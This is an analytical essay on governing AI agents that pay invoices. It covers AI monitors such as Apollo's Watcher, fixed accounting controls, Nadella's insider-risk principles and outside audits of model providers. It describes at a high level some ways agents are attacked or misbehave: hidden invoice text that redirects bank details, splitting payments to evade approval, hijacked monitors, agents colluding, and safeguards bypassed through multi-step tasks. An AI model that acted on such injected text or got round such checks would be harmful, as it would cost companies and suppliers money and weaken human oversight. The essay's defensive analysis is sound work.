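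Apollo Research says that in its own traffic, the rules settle 55% of actions, and the cheap model checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to the stronger one. It also says Watcher blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions, so a person would have little to review.

These are the seller's figures, and they come from Apollo's own coding work. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files, which the rules can safely approve. With an invoice agent, a larger share of actions might go to the two models, which would raise the cost.

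The models score each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and the customer chooses the score at which Watcher steps in. Payments are among the risks it covers, and sending money without clear authorisation scores 9. But sending money is the invoice agent's job, so the score depends almost entirely on what counts as authorised. A payment to supplier 2207's usual account should pass, but the same payment should not pass an hour after an email changed the account number. Watcher could distinguish the two only if it had access to both the change and the manufacturer's rule about it.

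Watcher also has slower monitors that check a stretch of the session in the background for patterns that no single action would reveal. One of these might detect five $1,000 transfers for the same invoice, though perhaps only after some had gone through.

In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 93% of high-severity failures (those scoring 8 to 10), including all that scored 9 or 10, and blocked none of the harmless actions (1 to 3). It added an estimated 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo built the test set of 1,965 actions by inserting faults into records of real coding sessions. This is a sensible method, but neither figure covers the awkward cases in between, which a company's staff would argue about most. Apollo found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were best at assigning the reference scores. Watcher's default models come from the same two companies, so a risk that both companies'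 models underrate might not show up in the results.

### What could compromise the supplier

Critics say that a company selling monitors profits from alarm, and this is plainly true of its marketing. Sysdig's launch announcement, for example, mentions the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear that the product will be alarmist. The customer learns of a false alarm when a supplier complains that a genuine invoice was paid late, but it may never notice a forged invoice that the monitor let through. The accounts-payable manager, who wants invoices paid on time, may also prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts. These pressures seem more likely to make monitors raise too few alarms than too many, and too few is arguably worse.

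A separate supplier is also one more company reading the manufacturer's invoices and bank details. Apollo stores and scores sessions from the hosted version of Watcher on its own cloud servers. Customers can run Watcher on their own machines instead, but according to Apollo Research, the default set-up still needs accounts with model providers. Their models score the actions, so those companies receive parts of the agent's work. Large customers can avoid this by connecting a model they host themselves. Someone could also hijack the monitor, so Gartner's analysts recommend monitoring guardian agents too and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions. A hijacked monitor that can only approve or hold payments could let a forged invoice through, but it couldn't send money itself.

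The monitor may run on a model from the company it is supposed to check. By default, Watcher Live uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its cheap model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as its stronger one. If the agent also runs on an OpenAI model, then an OpenAI model decides which of the agent's actions Claude reviews, and Claude never sees the ones it wrongly approves. Apollo replies that customers can choose other models and that combining models from different makers helps. In its experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. Lin writes in *Splunk Observability + Galileo* that Galileo, another monitoring company, built its own small models for the job. That removes the dependence on a large provider, though a small model may understand less about an unusual payment.

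Some suppliers also work for the providers. In 2026 Apollo Research ran pilot projects with Anthropic and OpenAI in which it attacked the monitors built into their coding agents to find weaknesses. It is also working with both companies to make Watcher fit with those monitors. This work probably makes Apollo better at building monitors, and Apollo has published accounts of both pilots. But Watcher needs the providers' hooks and Apollo's research needs their cooperation, and Apollo could lose both if it embarrassed them.

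Finally, an independent supplier may not stay independent. In April 2026 Cisco announced that it intended to buy Galileo. Splunk, which is part of Cisco, confirms that the purchase is complete and that Galileo's product is now called Splunk Agent Observability. In July LayerLens described Arize as still independent, but in August Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million (Dynatrace, 2026). *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported that the deal had closed by 2 October. *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a November market survey by the research publisher Frontier, lists several other specialists under larger companies' names, including Lakera under Check Point and CalypsoAI under F5.

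How much a sale matters depends on the buyer. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo created a direct conflict of interest, because OpenAI sells agents that Promptfoo's software tests. Cisco isn't one of the big model providers, so it has much less reason to hide a fault in an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The bigger risk for Galileo's customers is that the product will come to work best with Cisco's other software. LayerLens, a competitor, says it already does. That would weaken the argument about coverage more than the one about conflicts of interest.

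### A test of independence

A buyer can test a supplier's claim to be independent by asking about five things.

| What to check | Question for the supplier | Answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns you, and can we leave if that changes? | The owner sells the agent or its model, or the contract continues after a sale |
| Revenue | How much of your income comes from model providers? | A large share, or the supplier won't say |
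| Underlying model | Whose model makes the decisions? | The agent's maker supplies it, and the customer can't replace it |
| Custody of logs | Who keeps the records, and in what form? | The supplier has the only copy, or the customer loses access when the contract ends |
| Power to stop the agent | Does a payment wait for your approval? | The monitor only sends alerts, or payments go through when it is offline |

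Few suppliers will answer every question well, and a weak answer doesn't always rule a supplier out. If the manufacturer mainly wants evidence for disputes, who holds the logs matters most, and Watcher does well on this because customers can keep the records on their own systems. If the manufacturer wants to stop forged invoices, the underlying model and the power to stop a payment matter more.

That power is also the easiest to overstate, because Watcher can block an action before it runs only through hooks in software that Anthropic and OpenAI control. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a stronger arrangement, in which a checkpoint sits between the agent and its tools and the agent never gets unrestricted credentials. The invoice agent would then have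 no login that could pay anyone directly, so every payment would have to go through the checkpoint. Only the manufacturer can set this up, because it issues the logins. It would also have to decide whether a checkpoint failure should delay payments to genuine suppliers or let all payments through unchecked.

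## The case for controls held by the company that uses the agent

The manufacturer already decides which logins its invoice agent gets. Some people think it should also make every other decision about what the agent may do, whoever supplies the model or the monitor. Nadella (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay published on 10 October. Its central claim is that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

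Nadella's argument starts from how little anyone understands about models. An engineer can usually trace misbehaviour in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet trace a model's output to particular training data or numbers inside the model. A provider that promises good behaviour is therefore predicting something it can't fully explain, and Nadella says that despite such promises, a company that uses the model is still responsible for what the model does on its behalf.

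Nadella suggests that companies treat models like employees with access to important systems. Companies can't see inside these employees' heads either. The employees may make mistakes, or an outsider may trick or bribe them, so companies give each one an identity, limit their access and log what they do. A clerk also doesn't set her own spending limit, and Nadella applies the same rule to models. He cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

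The comparison with employees is imperfect, because a clerk who steals may lose her job or go to prison, and no similar penalty applies to a model. Since fear of punishment does not restrain agents, limits on access matter more for them than for employees.

### The seven principles

Nadella lists seven principles, which make four kinds of demand:

- Power over the agent. The company itself determines what a model can access and do ("independent controls"). It also assumes that an attacker may already control the model, so an authorised person must be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task ("containment"). Nadella compares this to an emergency brake.
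- Evidence. Every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that a person can read ("observe everything"), and no single model controls both the system's behaviour and the evidence about it ("independent auditability").
- Checking. The company keeps testing the whole system, including how it handles attacks and odd cases ("verifiability"). No important outcome depends on one model alone, and no model has sole charge of verifying its own work ("model diversity").
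- Openness about failure. The people affected hear about it promptly, and the industry learns which controls failed ("incident disclosure").

The manufacturer could do most of this without anyone's permission, but it can't make a provider disclose an incident. Nadella also calls access to a model's chain of thought non-negotiable, and only the provider can grant that. He adds that the chain of thought isn't reliable evidence, because nobody knows how to make models report their reasoning faithfully. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that he names no standard, timeline or specific technology for containment, and doesn't say who would write the standards.

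### Applying the principles to the invoice agent

Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* illustrates the central claim with an example close to accounts payable, in which a model may recommend a transaction but not approve it or carry it out. The invoice agent currently registers suppliers, matches invoices and sends payments. The manufacturer would have to change several settings to remove its power to send payments.

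The first is the agent's login. Companies often let an agent borrow an employee's access, and IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* reports that the connectors between agents and company systems often run on their developers' own credentials. An invoice agent with the finance director's login could do anything the director can. Microsoft's annual security report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), describes the core failure in identity management as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". The agent should have its own login, limited to reading orders, delivery records and the supplier file, and entering draft payments.

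The accounting system would then release a draft payment only if it matched an order the purchasing department had entered and a delivery the warehouse had recorded. The agent must not be able to edit either record, because it could then make the records match an incorrect payment. A person would approve each new supplier and each change of bank details after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

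A person would also approve payments above a certain amount. The system should apply this threshold to the total paid against each order, across all invoices and days, so that an agent couldn't avoid approval by splitting a payment into smaller invoices. Five invoices of $1,000 against order 7713, for example, would count as $5,000.

It matters that the accounting system, rather than the agent, decides when to call for a person. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, a legal commentary, quotes the same Microsoft report as calling over-reliance on human review "a systemic risk", because an attacker can often manipulate the system that decides when to ask. Unlike a rule that sends "unusual" invoices to a person, a rule that sends every change of bank details leaves the agent no decision to make.

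Someone on duty at the company would stop the agent mid-task by canceling its login. This works even if the agent's vendor can't be reached, but it won't recall payments already on their way to the bank, so the same person also needs the power to hold the outgoing batch. Stopping the agent can also leave work half done, such as a payment that appears in the ledger but never reached the bank, and someone has to find these cases before restarting it. The company should probably rehearse these steps.

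A company could let the agent keep reading records but stop it from changing them, which is less drastic than suspending it. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) lists this among the controls that Microsoft announced in October. The agent could go on matching invoices while payments waited, and staff may be more willing to use a control that interrupts less work. Whoever uses it needs real authority. According to Mondaq, an agent's inventory record may name its builder, requester and administrator even though none of them is expected to suspend it.

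The threshold will do little to limit the agent if the accounts-payable manager can raise it on a busy Friday. One person in finance should propose any change to the settings, and someone in the risk department should approve it. If the company's coding agent maintains the accounting system with an administrator's login, it could also rewrite the invoice agent's limits, which would then no longer be outside a model's reach.

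### What fixed limits can and can't stop

None of these controls needs an AI monitor. Together they would deal with a good many failures.

| Failure | Do fixed rules stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details | Yes | The agent's login can't change them |
| The agent invents a supplier and pays it | Yes | The login can't create suppliers |
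| The agent splits a payment to avoid approval | Yes | The threshold counts the total paid against the order |
| The agent pays one invoice twice | Usually | The total would exceed the value of the order, unless the order covers repeated deliveries |
| The agent accepts a price 2% too high | Often not | Many companies let small differences through so that rounding doesn't hold up payments |
| A clerk approves forged bank details and the agent pays | No | The payment meets every rule |
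| The agent pays for cardboard of the wrong grade | No | The order, delivery record and invoice all agree |

The last case is a plausible but wrong payment within the limit. The warehouse counted the boxes, but nobody checked the grade. A fixed rule can only compare records, and here they all match. Only someone who had heard the complaints from the packing line, or perhaps a monitor with access to them, would know to hold the payment.

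Limits still cap the loss from errors they can't detect. If the agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day and an accountant checks the payments every five working days, the agent can't lose more than $100,000 between checks. But the limit will also delay genuine payments at the end of a busy month.

Payment rules also don't stop an agent from leaking information. Mondaq reports Microsoft's finding that, over 90 days, 52% of the attack activity observed against AI systems on Microsoft's cloud involved malicious links passed through the output of models and tools, and 10% involved abuse of identities and credentials. These figures don't show how often the attacks worked or what they cost. To stop the invoice agent from sending suppliers' bank details to a stranger's website, the manufacturer would need another fixed rule, a list of the only addresses the agent may contact.

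### Nested black boxes

AI monitors are still useful because fixed rules miss some errors. Nadella thinks companies should use models to test and verify each other. But he warns that if nobody can see inside the working model, the software that runs it or the model that watches it, the company has only "nested black boxes". Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* gives the example of a company that uses one model to do a task, a second to check the work and a third to monitor the process. The company has several layers of checking but may not be able to explain the result of any of them.

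Every AI monitor has this problem, whether it comes from the model provider, an independent supplier or Microsoft. Buying the monitor from someone else can remove a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the monitor easier to inspect.

The manufacturer can limit the damage from a monitor's mistakes by allowing it only to tighten control. The monitor could hold a payment or narrow the agent's access, but it could never release a payment that the fixed rules had stopped. If it made a mistake, it would cause a delay or miss a problem, and the fixed rules would still apply. The monitor should also record the facts behind each decision, such as "supplier 2207, account number changed an hour ago", so that a clerk can check them against the ledger.

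Microsoft's own products show how hard it is to keep to this. Project Perception, which Microsoft launched in July, uses teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a company's computer systems, investigate threats and fix problems. On 19 October, nine days after Nadella's essay, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced that Project Perception would also watch the agents a company uses. According to Mynavi News, the system would flag an expenses agent that read hidden instructions in a document and then tried to do something unrelated to expenses. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* reports that in extreme cases the controls can stop and isolate the agent.

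Microsoft calls the supervisors "Guardian Agents", after Gartner's term. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* noted in its headline that the company plans to fight rogue bots with more AI. The implied criticism is fair up to a point, because guardian agents are also agents, and Business Today quotes Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft's security business, as warning that agents will "collude with other agents to reach their objectives".

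Microsoft's answer is that people set the policies and approval conditions, and the guardians work within them. This is a good answer when a guardian narrows an agent's access, but it is less convincing for Dynamic Permissions, another October feature. Mynavi News says this feature grants access for the agent's current work and withdraws it afterwards. If an AI model judged what the work required, hidden text in an invoice might mislead it into allowing a change of bank details. The manufacturer would want some permissions that only a person could grant.

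Customers also have to trust Microsoft about some of Project Perception's quality. Bug.hr's *Microsoft objavio vlastiti sigurnosni AI model za obranu*, citing the New York Times, reports that Microsoft didn't give the security model behind it to independent evaluators before release. Microsoft bases its claim that the system beats OpenAI's and Anthropic's on internal measurements, the kind of assurance Nadella tells companies not to rely on.

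### Is the argument just a sales pitch?

Nadella himself connected the essay to the product. Business Today quotes him as saying that with the October expansion, "we're putting that principle into practice". On 12 November, in *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026), Microsoft invited customers to conference sessions on controlling their "agentic insiders". Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that the company presented the product at the conference on 17 November as Microsoft Perception, with several of its security agents generally available.

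Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) says that a TechCrunch writer found Microsoft's approach self-serving. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and builds its own models, but it also wants companies to buy its security tools instead of the labs'. If customers come to see models as interchangeable and untrustworthy, more of the money will go to whoever sells the controls around them. Nadella had already warned in June, before the October essay, against companies ceding value to "a few models that eat everything they see", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

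Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, agrees that "Microsoft sells the watcher" but still gives the argument weight, because companies rarely criticize systems in which they have billions at stake. This seems too generous, because Gallot's warning covers all frontier models "regardless of their origin". It therefore doesn't drive customers to a rival's model, and it gives all customers a reason to buy security tools.

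Nadella's argument doesn't depend on buying Microsoft's products. If the manufacturer accepted it and bought nothing from Microsoft, it would still do almost everything described above, because separate logins, matching rules and second approvers are ordinary accounting controls that existed before AI agents. The argument doesn't show that a company needs guardian agents, although one with thousands of agents would probably need some automatic way to keep track of them.

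If the manufacturer did buy its agent, login system and monitor from Microsoft, it would choose the settings but rely on Microsoft's software to enforce them. A fixed limit is still easy to test. An employee can use the agent's login in a test copy of the accounting system and see whether it allows a change to a supplier's bank details. This test works no matter who wrote the software, but no test that simple could show whether a model will behave as intended.

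### Too few staff, tired approvers and impatient managers

Many companies don't have the people for this. Gadget's *Project Perception links cyber agents* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 63% of cybersecurity roles in South Africa were partly or fully unfilled. But choosing the most useful settings for the invoice agent takes someone who understands accounts payable, and a small firm has fewer systems to configure. If it has only one bookkeeper, the owner can approve new suppliers and changes of bank details. Upkeep is harder because agents gain access over time and, according to Microsoft findings reported by Mondaq, companies rarely remove it. Logins that expire unless someone renews them would help.

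A deeper problem with human approval is that people stop checking. Another legal commentary on Mondaq argues that this is a predictable response to a reliable system and that training won't cure it. If an agent is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one payment feels irrational. The commentary cites the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots it says had lost the habit of checking the machine, but it gives no figures for people who approve payments. With an agent that is 99.7% accurate, a clerk who approves 1,000 payments will see three bad ones. If each payment takes two minutes to review, she'll need about 33 hours to find them, assuming she stays alert.

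The manufacturer can improve these odds by giving her fewer payments to approve. Suppose fixed rules release 960 of the payments and send her the 40 riskiest, including two of the three bad ones. One in twenty of the payments she reviews is then wrong, and she has time to phone the supplier. For the payments she never sees, Mondaq recommends random checks outside the normal queue. Checking a random 100 of the other 960 would have only about a one in ten chance of finding the remaining bad payment, but it would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected every invoice, such as overpaying by 2%. The manufacturer could also measure how well approval works by planting a few fake requests to change bank details and counting how many its approvers catch.

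The hardest objection to answer is that the managers who want payments to go out quickly may also control the budget for checking them. The Mondaq commentary notes that colleagues see people who refuse to click "approve" as creating friction. The company can give the risk department the final say over limits, charge losses from bad payments to the unit that runs the agent, and report agents' permissions to the board, as Microsoft's security report recommends. But senior management decides whether to do any of this, and if the chief executive cares more about speed, no one else in the company can insist on it. A company has a strong reason to take care when the agent could lose the company's money, but a weaker one when the harm would fall mainly on others, such as suppliers whose bank details the agent leaks.

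## The case for outside auditors of the model providers

The manufacturer can limit what its invoice agent does and check the payments it makes, but it can't see how the provider built the model or runs it. If the provider says it trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, the manufacturer can test that claim with a few forged invoices, but it can't examine the training, find out which test results the provider left out of the system card, or check whether anyone at the provider reads the alerts from its monitors. The supplier of an independent monitor can't do these things either, because it is also an outsider. Some people therefore want auditors to inspect the providers from the inside.

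Outside audits of providers matter even to a company with good controls. Fixed limits don't catch a wrong payment that looks plausible, so the manufacturer depends partly on the model's judgment to avoid one, and the provider can change that judgment with an update. The manufacturer's invoices and bank details also pass through the provider's servers, where the manufacturer's controls don't apply. Since ten thousand customers can't each send inspectors to Anthropic, one competent team could inspect it and report to them all.

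*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers at the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Those institutes are public bodies, though, so we can't infer from their success how well an auditor chosen by the developer would do.

### What the auditors would examine

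Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with access to confidential material verify a provider's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or customers' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An agent paying a forged invoice would count as unintended behaviour. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work from the plan.

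They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give customers the wrong idea about everything else. They describe four ways this can happen, which might look like this to a customer:

- The auditor tests the provider's best-known model, but the invoice agent runs on a smaller, cheaper one.
- The findings were right in March, but in April the provider loosened a filter or gave the model a new tool.
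- The model refuses a harmful request in a chat, but helps with it when an agent breaks the job into many steps.
- The service that customers log in to is secure, but the servers that store the model aren't. A thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards.

Auditors would therefore also look at the provider's computing hardware and at how it makes decisions. Records of computing use can reveal a model that the provider trained but didn't mention. Interviews can reveal that staff skip a release check required by written policy. Findings go out of date quickly, so each one would state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, and would lapse when those conditions changed.

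The plan leaves out companies that only use models built by others, so the auditor wouldn't look at the manufacturer's instructions to its agent or at the agent's login. Brundage and colleagues accept that such companies need separate checks, but argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. That seems right for an audit of the agent's judgment but too strong for an audit of its permissions, which an auditor can test without knowing anything about the model.

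### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks testing a model can't offer as much assurance as one who has spent three years inside the company. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that anyone who reads an audit opinion knows how much work went into it. Suppose a provider claims that its safeguards stop 99% of the hidden instructions in customers' documents. The AAL would show how much work the auditor had done to check that claim.

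At AAL-1, "limited assurance", the auditor tests one system through much the same connection that customers use, but can also read the model's chain of thought and turn off some safety filters. The auditor also reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff. It should notice if the safeguards fail against standard attacks, but otherwise it can say only that it found no evidence of failure. It takes the provider's word for most other things. The authors concede that some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

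At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", the auditor spends months gathering most of the evidence it relies on. It repeats a sample of the provider's tests, which would show whether the 99% figure came from selecting favorable results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers get, and compares what staff do with what the policies require. It still assumes that the provider isn't actively deceiving it and that its samples are representative.

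At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the auditors stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and watch continuously for changes. They should notice if the provider quietly weakens the safeguards in the second year. They could still miss sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring equipment.

At AAL-4, "very high assurance", the auditors assume that the provider may be trying to cheat. Several teams work separately, make unannounced visits and test computer chips for signs of tampering. The authors intend this level for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, and a company buying an invoice agent needs far less assurance.

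| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon.

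For a business customer, AAL-2 is probably the level worth asking for, because it is the first one designed to catch a provider that chooses easy tests or plays down bad results. An audit would be expensive for one customer, but many customers could share the cost. If a provider had 10,000 business customers, a $1 million audit would cost each of them $100.

### The rules on independence

The paper's rules for auditors mostly come from accounting. A lead auditor may not own shares in the provider, and anyone else on the team who does must disclose them. An audit firm must keep its audits separate from any consulting work and shouldn't depend heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but the paper suggests this may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier companies to audit. People who move between a provider and an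 auditor would have to wait before working on that provider's audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a provider to shop around for lenient terms.

These rules are hard to follow because there are few experts, and many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. One proposal is to let a recent employee of a provider do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such ties. This is a sensible compromise if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to question it.

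Payment is harder to deal with. The auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, but Brundage and colleagues recognise that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still want the provider to hire it again. They call for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. The provider may still pay for audits at the two lower levels. Someone else must pay at AAL-3, so the strictest rule applies to audits that nobody could yet carry out when they wrote.

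They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

### What a buyer can get today

If the manufacturer asks its provider for independent evidence now, it may well receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These are useful, but they don't show that an agent pays the right people.

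A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, so a buyer should ask for Type 2. A Type 2 report can show the manufacturer whether the provider removes former employees' access and requires approval for changes to its software.

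An audit of "processing integrity," which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, may miss a weakness in the invoice agent because the auditor tests the controls that the provider has described. If none of them deals with hidden instructions in documents, the auditor has no reason to test for those. A SOC 2 report also normally lists controls that the provider expects its customers to operate, such as restricting logins. The manufacturer should read that list closely, because the auditor's opinion assumes that customers operate those controls.

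ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and their effects on people, and corrects problems. Unlike SOC 2, the standard deals with AI directly, but it concerns how the company is run and sets no maximum error rate. A provider could follow its risk process faithfully and still release a model that accepts one forged invoice in fifty. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and these may not include the product the manufacturer is buying.

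The manufacturer could instead pay a specialist to test the agent itself. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviews people who do this work. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are competent, and that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many situations. An auditor may have to test small parts of an agent and then judge that the whole is probably safe. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she has to work out with every client what "good" means. A test designed this way can suit one company's invoices well, but the manufacturer couldn't use the results to compare two agents tested by different firms.

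### Evaluators inside the company

Providers could let auditors in without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. An evaluator who works beside the staff can see a dispute about a release as it happens, while an annual auditor might see only the final memo. That access could come close to AAL-3.

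But a provider that promises to admit evaluators still controls most of what makes them independent. A buyer would want to know who picks and pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without the provider's consent, and what happens if the provider dismisses them. The external auditor promised in the White House Accord might not fill the same role, because it could assess a company's controls without working inside the company day to day.

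### Licensed verifiers

The government could also license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). It would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and the IVOs would work out how to test for them. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. *Liability for misuse of models* discusses an early version by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which certification was voluntary and developers that took part would be protected from claims for damages when customers misused their models.

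The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill grew out of a discussion draft published in June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that under the draft, an IVO that found a serious threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to step in. The draft dealt with catastrophic risks, so an auditor following it would have had little reason to test how a model handles routine business tasks such as processing invoices.

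A Fortune (2026) commentary supporting the bill points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. The comparison is fair with respect to incentives, but aircraft inspectors work to detailed standards built up over decades. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of that kind.

California already has a law on IVOs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO, so buyers may have to wait a year or more for the first one. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that no company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept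 payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The law applies to AI systems in general, so the vendor of an invoice agent could also ask for an assessment.

The legislature removed developers' main incentive to seek an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. This change also means that a lenient audit would do less damage to an injured customer's case.

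On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies use to comply with state AI law. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove it from the register. An auditor can't take on an audit if its financial or business ties are likely to impair its independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. That is much weaker than the waiting period in *Frontier AI Auditing*, since an auditor could give a company a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there.

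Other states are exploring similar ideas. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

### Compulsory audits

The FRONTIER Act would combine licensing with mandatory audits, but a law can also require audits without creating IVOs. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. The great advantage of this approach is that a careless provider can't decline. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that most need an audit opt out, leaving the careful ones to bear the cost.

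Anthropic has also called for mandatory outside evaluation, in a June 2026 proposal that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Developers of advanced models would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review stating where it disagreed. It would have to protect trade secrets but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including about how the developer behaved during the review. Being able to report on the developer's behavior is valuable because a provider that delayed or refused access could expect its customers to hear about it.

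OpenAI also says it wants binding national rules. Lehane announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supports both California laws in the meantime. But Fathom considers OpenAI's proposals the weakest of those it compares, because developers would hire their own auditor and the government could only advise on a release. Anthropic would let the government block a release.

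The largest providers may be asking for regulation in order to burden smaller rivals. A $1 million audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. Limiting the duty to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, mostly deals with this. A more practical worry is that auditors could keep using today's immature tests because the law requires them.

### Who hires the referee?

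The main objection to IVOs is that the developers would usually choose and pay them. AI Frontiers, in the essay on referees, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that this gives IVOs a financial reason to go easy. If two are equally well licensed and one asks harder questions, a provider in a hurry will hire the other. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, since the IVO can lose next year's fee instead. (The essay says that SB 813 failed, but the revised version is now law and expressly allows the kind of payment the essay objects to.)

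The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a provider loses money, while an auditor that makes the same mistake might lose only some of its reputation. Suppose an insurer covers a provider for a single $100 million claim, and the true chance of that claim is 2% a year. The insurer needs to charge at least $2 million a year. If it understates the chance as 1% to win the business and charges $1 million, it will lose an average of $1 million a year.

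Trout (2024) proposes a public insurance programme for disasters caused by AI models. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. These developers alone would be liable for the harm, even if they had not been careless, because Trout thinks they can prevent it at the lowest cost.

Insurance has weaknesses too. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that sets its premiums too low may look successful for years before a large claim arrives. One fault in a popular model could also hit thousands of companies in the same week, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to bear. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the government cover the part of such losses that the private market can't. That may be necessary,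 but insurers lose less by being lax when the government pays more of the losses.

An insurer also cares only about losses that somebody can claim for. If the provider isn't responsible for forged invoices under the manufacturer's contract, the provider's insurer has no reason to ask how often the model accepts them. In a post for the Institute for Law and AI, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company suggests that insurers might protect their customers through legal manoeuvres instead of reducing harm.

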